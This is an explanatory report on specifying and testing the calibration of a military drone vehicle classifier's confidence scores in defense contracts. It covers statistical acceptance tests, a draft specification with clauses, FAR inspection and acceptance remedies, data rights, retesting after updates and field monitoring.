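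A better statistical test is unlikely to reduce these numbers much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which studies software that checks the reasoning steps of language models, notes that for a fixed number of answers the exact binomial test is the most powerful test that adds no randomness of its own. Two popular alternatives did not beat it in any of 21 comparisons. The paper's method did lose power when it corrected for a search over many possible cut-offs, which is a good reason to name the decision threshold in the contract instead of looking for a favourable one in the test data.

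The accuracy floor also has to change with the scores. A floor of 95% amounts to a tolerance of 0.02 when the top scores average 0.97. If the delivered classifier's top scores average 0.99, the same floor would allow a 5% error rate, five times what the scores imply. The office can avoid this by defining the floor as the band's average score minus the tolerance, calculated from the delivered scores before anyone looks at the true classes.

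### Who has to prove what

An office might instead write that the test shall find "no statistically significant miscalibration". A weak test then favors the contractor, because the tester assumes that the classifier is calibrated and rejects it only if the errors would be unlikely under that assumption.

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of its top answers. A good version is right 95% of the time, and a bad one is right 90% of the time, so its error rate is twice what 0.95 implies. Under one rule, the classifier fails if its error rate is significantly above 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Under the other, the contractor has to show with 90% confidence that more than 90% of the answers are right. The table gives the chance of passing.

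| Rule | Classifier | 22 answers | 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant overconfidence | Good | 98% | 95% |
| No significant overconfidence | Bad | 83% | 1% |
| Shown to be above 90% | Good | 32% | 99% |
| Shown to be above 90% | Bad | 10% | 7% |

With 22 answers, the significance rule passes the bad classifier five times out of six, because so small a test can detect very little. A contractor with a doubtful product would therefore want the smallest test it could negotiate. Under the bound, a contractor with a good classifier has a reason to ask for more images, since a larger test raises its chance of passing from 32% to 99%.

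The significance rule also works badly on very large tests. With 10,000 top answers, it would almost always reject a classifier that shows 0.95 confidence and is right 94% of the time, an error few crews would notice. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, make both criticisms of the classical test that medical statisticians use, which can reject calibration but never establish it.

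Placing the burden of proof on the contractor can be unfair, because the government usually holds the test images and a good classifier could fail if the government brings too few. The contract should therefore fix the number of answers needed to test each limit. If the test falls short of that number, the result should be recorded as "not shown" and should not count as a breach by the contractor. One possible consequence is that the system displays no score in that condition until someone collects the missing images.

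The burden also means that a classifier exactly at the minimum will usually fail. Version 2 of the drone classifier got 380 of 400 answers right in its top band, an observed accuracy of 95%, but the data support only about 93% at 90% confidence. An office that would be satisfied with such a classifier has to set a lower minimum.

### Published tests of calibration

Most published hypothesis tests assume that the classifier is calibrated unless there is enough evidence against it. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes a common method. The tester keeps the scores and simulates a true class for each image, using the scores as probabilities, so the classifier is calibrated on the simulated data by construction. The tester computes the calibration error on these data, repeats the process 1,000 times, and counts how often the simulated error exceeds the real one. In the survey's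 small example, the real class-wise error was 0.1787 and only 1.6% of the repeats exceeded it, so calibration was implausible. When the percentage is larger, the survey concludes only that there is not enough evidence of miscalibration.

The details of a calibration test can affect whether a model passes. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reports that consistency resampling, which also redraws the scores, rejected calibrated classifiers too often in experiments with ten classes. *T-Cal* (2022) splits the test data, simulates outcomes for one part, and checks whether the real and simulated outcomes could come from the same distribution. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers two tests. One limits false rejections at any sample size but has less power to detect real faults, and the other relies on a large-sample approximation.

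*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) comes closer to an acceptance test. Its tester accepts a classifier when the measured error is below a limit, and the test is good if it accepts calibrated classifiers clearly more often than those with an error of a given size. These two acceptance rates are two points on what reliability engineers call an operating characteristic curve.

Other methods draw a region around the whole curve of accuracy against confidence. One of them, the calibration belt, fits a smooth curve to the data. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) applies it to a medical-style risk model. On outside data, the belt showed that the model underestimated small risks and overestimated those above about 0.4. But when the sample is small, a belt that contains the diagonal doesn't prove that the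 model is well calibrated, because small samples produce wide belts.

Dimitriadis and colleagues built a band from exact binomial bounds that holds at every score simultaneously, so the tester can reverse the burden of proof and check whether the whole band stays within a tolerance of the diagonal. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the approach beyond yes-or-no outcomes. The band suits an office that expects units to change their decision thresholds, but it needs at least 5,000 answers to be usefully narrow and assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Decoys broke that assumption in version 1 of the drone classifier. When the assumption fails, the band's upper and lower edges can cross, which alerts the tester.

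Lane notes that modern statistical practice uses such tests to understand data and avoids treating them as verdicts, but acceptance requires a verdict. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) designs checks that return a single accept or reject decision and tolerate deviations too small to matter. His checks are for systems that predict quantities, such as a temperature or a robot's position, but checks for other systems involve the same design choices.

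### Testing for underconfidence

Valentin also offers checks that reject only overconfidence, since a robot near a cliff loses little by being too cautious about its position. Underconfidence can be a serious problem for crews using a cueing display, because they may never see an answer that is scored too low.

The top band is a poor place to test for underconfidence, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a score of 0.95 can therefore be at most 0.05 too low. Underconfidence causes harm just below the decision threshold. Suppose the answers scored between 0.80 and 0.95 average 0.88, and the office tolerates a gap of 0.05. The contractor must show that at most 93% of them are right, meaning at least 7% are wrong. With 500 answers, this requires at least 43 errors. A calibrated classifier would make about 60 and would pass 99% of the time.

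A contractor whose system makes too few errors to meet the calibration requirement can easily fix this by raising the system's confidence scores. The accuracy requirement stops contractors from adding errors on purpose.

Statisticians call the combination of an upper and a lower bound an equivalence test. The contractor has to reject two claims, that the scores are more than the tolerance too high and that they are more than the tolerance too low. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reversed this procedure and reported the smallest tolerance that the data could support. For version 2's launchers, with a gap of 0.12 on 100 answers, that would be about 0.17. The figure is useful in prototype reports because it reflects both the size of the error and the size of the test, and an office can use it to decide what tolerance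 to write into the contract. The contract has to fix that tolerance before the acceptance test.

### Forty-five frames of nine vehicles

All these sample sizes are valid only if the answers are independent, and answers from drone footage rarely are. If the 45 answers come from five frames of each of nine vehicles, and the classifier is either right on all five frames of a vehicle or wrong on all five, the test has only nine independent results. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would then pass with probability 0.95^9, or 63%. The consumer's risk would be 63% instead of 10%, and the test report would not show the difference.

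Real frames agree less than perfectly. A common approximation for the effective number of answers is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of frames for each vehicle and r is the correlation between the results on two frames of the same vehicle, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. With 230 answers from 23 vehicles, ten frames each, and r = 0.5, the effective number is 42. A test sized to show 99% accuracy would then be too small to show 95%.

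The tester could estimate r from prototype results, or resample whole vehicles instead of single frames when calculating the uncertainty, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did with its linked trials. Resampling fails when the classifier made no errors, which is the case that matters most here, because every resample also has no errors and the uncertainty appears to be zero. A simpler method is to count one answer per encounter, using a frame picked at random before the test. Where the crew sees a single score for a whole pass, that score is the natural one to test.

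Valentin considers the dependence between successive readings usually weak enough to ignore in the sequential settings he studies, but it is too strong to ignore when a drone circles a parked tank.

Separate encounters with the same vehicle are a harder case. Twenty flights over one captured launcher vary the light, angle and background, but not the paint or the dents. If the army owns three such launchers, the test measures how the classifier does on those three, however many flights there are. The test plan should therefore set a minimum number of distinct vehicles as well as the number of answers, though for rare foreign equipment that minimum may be very low.

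### Twelve limits

Setting a limit for each of two vehicle classes in six conditions gives twelve limits. If each has a 10% producer's risk and the results are independent, a classifier that is good on all twelve passes them all with a probability of 0.9 to the power 12, or 28%. Holding the producer's and consumer's risks to 10% for each limit takes 628 answers, so the office would need 7,536 separate encounters for a test that rejects a good classifier 72% of the time.

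Valentin describes the standard correction for running several significance tests, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. Holm's variant is slightly less strict. Applied to the "no significant overconfidence" rule, the correction protects the contractor but makes the government more likely to accept a bad classifier. With twelve checks of 400 answers each, the bad classifier that is right 90% of the time would pass any one check 10% of the time, compared with 1% without the correction.

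A classifier must pass every limit to be accepted, so one that is bad on any limit has at most a 10% chance of acceptance, however many other limits there are. The consumer's risk, which is the government's, therefore needs no correction for the number of limits, although the producer's risk does. Applying a Bonferroni correction to the consumer's risk would make a test that is already too harsh on good classifiers even harsher.

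The remedy that needs the least testing is to set fewer limits. With three limits instead of twelve, the chance of rejecting a good classifier drops to 27%, and the office can still require the contractor to report results for the other nine. Keeping all twelve and cutting the producer's risk to about 0.9% each brings the overall chance back to 10%, but takes roughly 1,300 answers per limit.

Allowing a retest on new images takes less testing on average, since only the failed limits need it. If a good classifier has a 10% chance of failing a limit once, it has a 1% chance of failing twice, and over twelve limits the chance of rejection is 11%. A retest also helps bad classifiers. One exactly at the minimum would pass a limit 19% of the time in two attempts. To keep that at 10%, the office has to run each attempt at a 5% consumer's risk, which takes about 900 answers. The contract therefore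 has to include the retest rule and the stricter numbers from the start, because granting a second attempt that the contract didn't provide for nearly doubles the office's risk.

Evidence from earlier tests can also reduce the amount of new testing needed. In the DOT&E example, a Bayesian plan, which gives formal weight to prior results, requires 2,940 miles of testing with one failure allowed, compared with 7,780 miles for the ordinary plan, at the same consumer's risk and a producer's risk of only 5%. Under the guidance, the program can't simply pool the data, and it should state in advance which earlier results count and how the analysis accounts for different conditions. For a classifier, the obvious earlier results to use are those from prototype tests in the same condition, but only if the contractor hasn't retrained the model since.

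## A draft calibration specification, clause by clause

If the whole requirement is "The classifier shall provide well-calibrated confidence scores in operational conditions," the contractor can choose the measure, the tolerance, the set of images and the number of answers. The draft below replaces that sentence for the imaginary drone classifier, which sorts vehicles into 20 classes for a crew that acts on scores of 0.95 or above. All numbers in the draft are invented.

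> DRAFT FOR ILLUSTRATION. NOT OFFICIAL TEXT.
>
> 1. **Score.** For each encounter with an object, the software shall report one class and one confidence score from 0 to 1, which is the probability that the object belongs to that class. All limits apply to the score that the software shows the crew or sends to another system. The display shall round scores down.
>
> 2. **Measure.** The calibration gap of a group of answers is their average score minus the share of them that are correct. The program in Attachment 1 shall compute every result, and its output governs.
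>
> 3. **Limits.** For answers scored 0.95 or above, the gap shall not exceed 0.03 (threshold) or 0 (objective). This limit applies separately to (a) all such answers in each condition in clause 4, (b) those that name "tank" and (c) those that name "launcher".
>
> 4. **Conditions and mix.** The conditions are clear air (visibility of 3 km or more) and haze (1 to 3 km), each by day and at dusk. The test images shall have the class mix in Attachment 2, including its share of objects outside the 20 classes. When the software can detect that it is outside these conditions, it shall show the class without a score.
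>
> 5. **Test.** For each limit, the government shall test 425 answers from separate encounters, on images that the contractor has not seen. The classifier passes if a classifier overconfident by exactly 0.03 would make as few errors at most 5% of the time. The contractor may retake a failed limit once, on new images. If the government cannot supply 425 answers, the result is "not shown", the contractor is not in breach, and the software shall show no score for that group.
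>
> 6. **Floors.** At least 75% of all answers shall be correct. At least 3% of all answers shall score 0.95 or above, and at least 0.8% shall be "launcher" answers that score 0.95 or above.

The table shows how five faulty products would fare under each wording.

| Product | What the contractor could argue under the one-sentence version | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, right on 80% of answers that average 0.97 | ECE is only 0.016 | Fails clause 3 |
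| Version 2, right on 83% of "launcher" answers scored 0.95 | Answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time | Fails clause 3(c) |
| Version 1 with every score capped at 0.94 | ECE is only 0.015 | Fails clause 6 |
| A program that always answers "truck, 0.30" | 30% of the images show trucks, so ECE is zero | Fails clause 6 |
| A classifier calibrated on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles | It is calibrated on the contractor's own test set | Fails clause 3 at a mix with few military vehicles |

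### What each clause prevents

Without clause 1, a contractor whose scores were wrong could say they were meant only as a ranking, not as probabilities. The clause also covers software between the network and the screen. If the display rounded 0.946 up to 0.95, the crew would act on an answer that the tester had counted as below the threshold. A tracker that combines several frames into one score could also produce a score that nobody had tested.

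Clause 2 is short because the attached program specifies how to compute the result. The gap in the draft is signed, and it needs only one confidence band, which starts at the decision threshold.

Clause 3 sets four limits, one for each of the two conditions and one for each of the two vehicle classes. They would still miss a launcher fault that appeared only in haze if accurate "launcher" scores in clear air offset it. Testing each class in each condition would catch that fault but give a good classifier more limits to fail by chance. The clause also sets no limit on underconfidence. Clause 6 stops the contractor from emptying the top band, but an office whose crews rely on cueing would add an underconfidence limit for scores just below the threshold.

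Clause 4 prevents a contractor from testing only in clear weather, on a convenient mix of vehicles, and claiming that the result applies generally. The counts in clause 5 assume that the office assembles its test images in the reference mix. If it includes a larger share of launchers, the program has to weight the answers, and 425 will no longer be enough.

Clause 5 expresses the limit as a maximum number of errors. If the scores in a group average 0.97, a classifier overconfident by exactly 0.03 would be right 94% of the time, and the rule allows 17 errors in 425 answers. If the scores average 0.99, the rule allows 10. A perfectly calibrated classifier with an average score of 0.97 has about a 90% chance of passing any one limit at the first attempt and about a 99% chance within two, so it passes all four limits about 96% of the time. A classifier overconfident by 0.03 has at most a 10%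 chance of passing a limit within two attempts.

Clause 6 requires the scores to be useful as well as calibrated. It sets a separate share for "launcher" because a contractor might otherwise meet limit 3(c) by never scoring a launcher above 0.94, and still reach 3% with tanks alone.

### Deriving the tolerance from the cost of errors

The tolerance in clause 3 has no accepted value, but an office can work one out from two numbers the unit supplies: the decision threshold and the lowest accuracy at which acting is still worthwhile.

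With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 1, a loss of 9), acting breaks even at an accuracy of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. The unit's threshold is 0.95, so an answer scored exactly 0.95 can be overconfident by up to 0.05 before acting on it loses value. The draft sets the limit at 0.03 to leave a margin, because the limit applies to the average gap in a group and some answers will be worse than average.

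The result depends heavily on the payoffs:

| Loss from a wrong action, if a right one gains 1 | Break-even accuracy | Room below a decision threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | None, because acting at 0.95 already loses |

In the last two rows, a stricter tolerance does not help, because no test can show that a gap is exactly zero. The unit has to raise its decision threshold instead. As a rule, the threshold should be at least the break-even accuracy plus the tolerance. If a wrong action carries a loss of 19, the break-even accuracy is 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.03, the crew should act only at 0.98 or above, and the office should write 0.98 into clauses 3 and 6.

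Next, the office can check how much the tolerance could reduce the crew's expected gain. When scores average 0.97, the crew expects to gain 10 × 0.97 − 9 = 0.70 units per action. A gap of 0.03 reduces that to 0.40. A commander who finds this loss too large can ask for a tighter tolerance, and the office can say how much more testing that would require. Loosening the tolerance to 0.05 would reduce the test from 425 answers per limit to about 180.

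The weak point is that few commanders would agree to put numbers on the payoffs. The law of war and the rules of engagement may also forbid an action that the arithmetic favors. It is easier to ask commanders for the break-even accuracy directly: "Of 100 answers like this one, how many could be wrong before you would rather not have acted on any of them?" If several commanders answer between 5 and 15, the break-even accuracy lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and the office can show them what each value would mean for the threshold. The office should keep the reasoning on file so that, when someone proposes relaxing the limit to save time, it is clear which losses the crews would have to accept.

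### Deliverables and data rights

A defense contract's Contract Data Requirements List sets out the documents and data that the contractor must deliver, and anything left off it may be hard to get later. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, found little guidance on what to put on the list for AI. Nagy, a Navy research engineer, based his proposals on a two-year project that built a mock system around two package-delivery robots. He recommends a separate AI development plan of five documents, including a measurement report, a test readiness report, and tables of classes with missing or sparse data. Those tables would be useful early on, since scores are likely to be unreliable for vehicles with few training images. He also suggests that the sponsor and the contractor agree on a dictionary of terms, which for this contract would have to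 define "confidence", "threshold" and "calibration error".

For calibration, the list needs at least these items:

| Deliverable | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Score file | For each answer: image and encounter number, scores for all 20 classes before and after recalibration, the displayed score, the model version | Recompute any result, change the class mix, recalibrate |
| Test log | Software versions, settings, class mix in use, random seeds, images that produced no answer | Repeat the test and explain differences |
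| Data record | Every image used in training or recalibration, with its flight and site, and the totals for each class | Check for overlap with the test images |
| Sealed copy of each version | A program that takes images and returns scores | Run the acceptance test and compare later versions |

When the government runs the acceptance test, it produces the score file itself if the software can export all the scores. The contractor has to deliver the same kind of file for its own earlier tests.

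The government needs the right to keep these items, use them for later versions, and give them to independent testers and support contractors. It does not need the model's internal weights for these purposes. Vendors have a legitimate worry about the score file, because a competitor could train its own classifier to imitate the 20 scores for each of thousands of images. Defense contracts use standard categories of data rights, which depend largely on who paid for the development, but the parties can negotiate a special license. That license could allow testing, monitoring and recalibration but forbid using the scores to train another product.

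A September 2026 General Services Administration (GSA) clause on large language models shows why the list should name logs and scores. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause's definition of "Data Outputs" excludes metadata and logs. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, adds that it also excludes technical information generated at system level. If an office copied that definition for a vehicle classifier, the contractor could argue that only the label "tank" was an output and that the 0.95 confidence score beside it was metadata.

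### Rejection, correction and price reduction

Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, covers inspection and acceptance. The government is rewriting the whole regulation. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) has required defense contracting officers to use a revised Part 46 and a revised defense supplement since 1 February 2026. Formal rulemaking is still under way, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) describes two sets of proposed rules, published in June and September, with a last set to come. Part 46 is not among the parts that Wiley lists for September, or those that Edwards (2026) lists for June in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*. The text may still change, so an office should check it again before signing a contract.

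For larger fixed-price supply contracts, the revised Part 46 still prescribes FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996). Under this clause, the contractor must inspect its own product first and may offer only items it found to conform. It must also keep complete inspection records and make them available during the contract, and afterwards for as long as the contract requires. The office should therefore set that period in the contract, for example as the classifier's service life.

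The government may test before acceptance, but under FAR it has no duty to the contractor to do so unless the contract promises a test. Clause 5 promises one because the contractor must prove its scores are calibrated and needs 425 answers to do so. The government must also accept or reject promptly. Under the revised Part 46, published as *FAR Overhaul*, a late rejection notice can in some cases count as acceptance by law. Establishing the true class of hundreds of vehicles may take weeks, so the contract should state how many days the test will last.

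If the classifier fails, the government can reject it or require correction. The contracting officer ordinarily has to let the contractor correct the fault at no extra cost to the government if the delivery schedule allows. Under some cost-reimbursement contracts, however, the government may have to pay for the recalibration. When the contractor offers the product again, it has to disclose the earlier rejection and, if required, what it changed. For a classifier, the office should always require it to say what it changed, because recalibrating on new images is quite different from trying ten temperatures until one looks better.

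The contracting officer may charge the contractor for a retest that follows a rejection. DoD requires the officer to consider how often retests have happened, what caused them, and what it would cost to recover the money. Under the draft, a perfectly calibrated classifier has about a 34% chance of failing at least one of the four limits on the first test. Charging the contractor for bad luck would be unfair, so the contract could make the government pay for the one retake in clause 5 and the contractor pay for any later test.

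If the contractor doesn't correct the fault promptly, the government can have someone else do it and charge the contractor, or terminate the contract for default. Having someone else correct calibration can be cheap, unlike most equipment repairs, which are slow and expensive to hand to someone else. An engineer with the score file and labelled images can fit a temperature, divide the logarithms of the 20 class scores by it, exponentiate the results, and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the same result as temperature scaling inside the network. It works for broad overconfidence, but a fault limited to launchers needs a separate correction for that class. For either correction, the government needs a license that allows it to change the displayed score.

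The contracting officer can also accept a classifier that fails, but the requirements for doing so depend on how serious the failure is. A major nonconformance is likely to make the product fail or materially reduce its usability, and a critical one is likely to create hazards or prevent a vital mission. For either, *FAR Overhaul* requires advice that the item is safe and will do its job, the agreement of the office responsible for the technical requirements, and a contract change with a price reduction or other compensation. For a minor nonconformance, the office administering the contract can usually accept the product on its own, often without a change in price. The draft should therefore state that failing clause 3 is at least a major nonconformance. Otherwise, someone who sees an acceptable accuracy figure might reasonably classify the failure as minor.

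Conditional acceptance suits calibration faults well because the crew could use the classifier with its score hidden while the contractor corrects the fault. The government takes the product, the contractor agrees to correct it by a fixed date, and the government generally withholds at least the estimated cost of the correction and the related profit. If the fault can't be corrected, the parties have to agree on a price reduction, and a failure to agree becomes a formal dispute. The parties can agree on the amounts more easily before anyone knows the result, for example by setting a price reduction that applies if the software cannot show a score in haze.

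Under FAR, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and whatever else the contract provides. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have found. If an office skips the calibration test in clause 5 and overconfidence shows up later, the contractor can argue that the test would have found it, so the defect was not latent and the government has lost its remedy. When a defect is found after acceptance and no other remedy is left, DoD directs the contracting officer to request a free repair, which the contractor can refuse.

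The office can protect itself by stating in the contract that acceptance under clause 3 isn't final until a set date, or by buying a warranty. Most defense warranties need approval from the head of the contracting office, who has to expect the benefits to exceed the cost. *FAR Overhaul* lists the difficulty of finding defects before acceptance among the reasons to consider a warranty, but also calls for a workable system for reporting defects. Crews seldom find out whether an answer was right, so the warranty should depend on repeating the acceptance test with new images, not on complaints from the field.

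### Prototype agreements and commercial purchases

The department often buys early AI systems through "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the FAR. These agreements include none of the rights above, including the rights to test and reject, unless the parties write them in. Milestone payments give the office some leverage, since it can pay one instalment when the contractor delivers the score file and another when the system passes clause 3. A prototype may be too immature for a fixed limit, but the first milestone doesn't need one. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, so the agreement should define "successful" to exclude prototypes with unreliable scores.

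For commercial purchases, the revised Part 46 requires the government to rely on the seller's existing quality system instead of doing its own testing before the seller offers the product, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. A seller of image software may never have tested the software's calibration. The office can still test the product before accepting it, but it should publish clauses 1 to 6 in the solicitation so that sellers can run their own tests and price the risk. More purchases may follow this route because the proposed rules would turn the preference for commercial products into a more direct instruction, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026).

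A commercial license may also forbid users to benchmark the software or publish results. The GSA clause is a precedent for overriding such terms, since it takes priority over conflicting terms of service and click-through licenses. It also reserves the government's right to run its own automated assessments of a language model and to suspend the model's use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A calibration clause could reserve the same two rights.

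### Retesting after an update

The draft needs a further clause to say what counts as a new version of the classifier:

> 7. Changes. Any change to the model, its recalibration, its list of classes, or the software that processes images before they reach it creates a new version. The contractor shall give 30 days' notice of each new version and describe the change. The government shall repeat the test in clause 5, on images not used for any earlier version, before crews see a score from the new version.

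Even a small change can matter. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that machine learning results are hard to reproduce because the starting weights and data order are random and software library versions differ. A contractor that retrains on exactly the same images therefore delivers a different classifier, whose scores need their own test.

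The sealed copies let the tester check some changes without repeating the full test. If the contractor has only updated a library, the tester runs both versions on the same stored images. If every score agrees to within, say, 0.001 and no score crosses 0.95, the earlier result still holds. This check only compares the two versions, so it needs no labels and can reuse old images. A recalibration needs the full test of clause 3 because it is meant to change which answers reach 0.95. If the contractor used temperature scaling, the answers stay the same, so the 75% accuracy floor doesn't need a new test.

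A contractor that builds its product on another company's model may not know when that model changes. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a company integrating a commercial language model may depend on the model's provider to learn of changes, though it remains responsible to the government. Harper reports that guidance attached to the Pentagon's October 2026 memo on language models makes a related point, that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. The prime contractor should therefore have to include clause 7 in its subcontracts.

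### Monitoring in the field

Testers can count how often the classifier gives high scores in the field without knowing the true class of any vehicle. If 4% of answers scored 0.95 or higher in the acceptance test, 1,000 encounters should produce about 40 such scores, with a standard deviation of about 6. Sixty would be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps the traffic, the camera or the paint on enemy vehicles. A changed share doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, but it gives the office a reason to check them.

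To check calibration properly, the office needs true classes for a random sample of high-scoring answers. Analysts could sample 50 a month and compare them with other sensors or later reports. They should report how many vehicles they could not identify. Collecting 425 answers would take about nine months, so this sampling would catch a slow decline but not a sudden one. For sudden changes, the office needs the right to hide the score at once and test again.

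If the battlefield has changed since acceptance, the contractor is not at fault. The classifier still conforms to clauses 3 and 4, so no remedy for defects applies. The office should buy an option for recalibration in advance, with a fixed price and deadline. Otherwise, it will have to negotiate with a single supplier while the crews have no score.

### Objections from budget staff, vendors and testers

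The test is expensive. At version 2's rates, only one answer in 100 is a "launcher" answer scored 0.95 or above, so collecting 425 would take about 42,500 separate encounters. Most of these can be ordinary traffic from archive footage, and the tester has to establish the true class only for the roughly 1,700 answers that reach 0.95. At 15 minutes each, that is about 425 hours of an analyst's time, plus the flights needed to find enough real launchers. Labelling a random 1,000 answers for the accuracy floor would add to this. Testing four updates a year would quadruple the cost, so a program with frequent updates should combine them into one or two releases.

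Some offices will be unable to pay for this, and clause 5 allows for it. If the launcher limit is too expensive, the result is "not shown" and the software displays "launcher" without a score. This saves the office money but leaves the crew without a score, although that score would have been unchecked. An office could also use a tolerance of 0.05 if the unit's decision threshold leaves enough room.

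Vendors and the department are both reluctant to share data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* notes that companies hold training and test data the department may not have access to, while the department holds sensitive mission data it may be unable to share. The draft mostly avoids this problem by having the vendor deliver a sealed program, which the government runs on its own images in its own facility, sending back only the results.

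The data record is harder, because a vendor may regard its list of training images as a trade secret. The vendor could instead deliver a digital fingerprint of each file, which would let the government find identical copies in the test set without seeing the vendor's images. The government could not use fingerprints to find a cropped copy or the next frame of the same video, so the vendor would still have to disclose the date and place of each collection, at least for images of military vehicles.

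Many testers hold that the government should specify only what the whole system does, because what matters is whether crews engage the right vehicles. They argue that a limit on an internal number adds cost and constrains the design, and that poor scores aren't a problem if crews perform well with them. This argument is right for any system in which no person or other software uses the score, and an office buying such a system should leave out clauses 1 to 5.

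Where crews do act on the score, a field trial of the whole system is too small to check the score's calibration. Suppose the trial produces 20 answers scored around 0.97. A calibrated classifier would make no errors on them 54% of the time, and one at the edge of the draft's tolerance would make none 29% of the time, so an error-free result does little to distinguish the two. If the trial goes badly, the contractor can blame the crew's training, and no one will have measured the score separately. The office still needs the field trial to test the crew.
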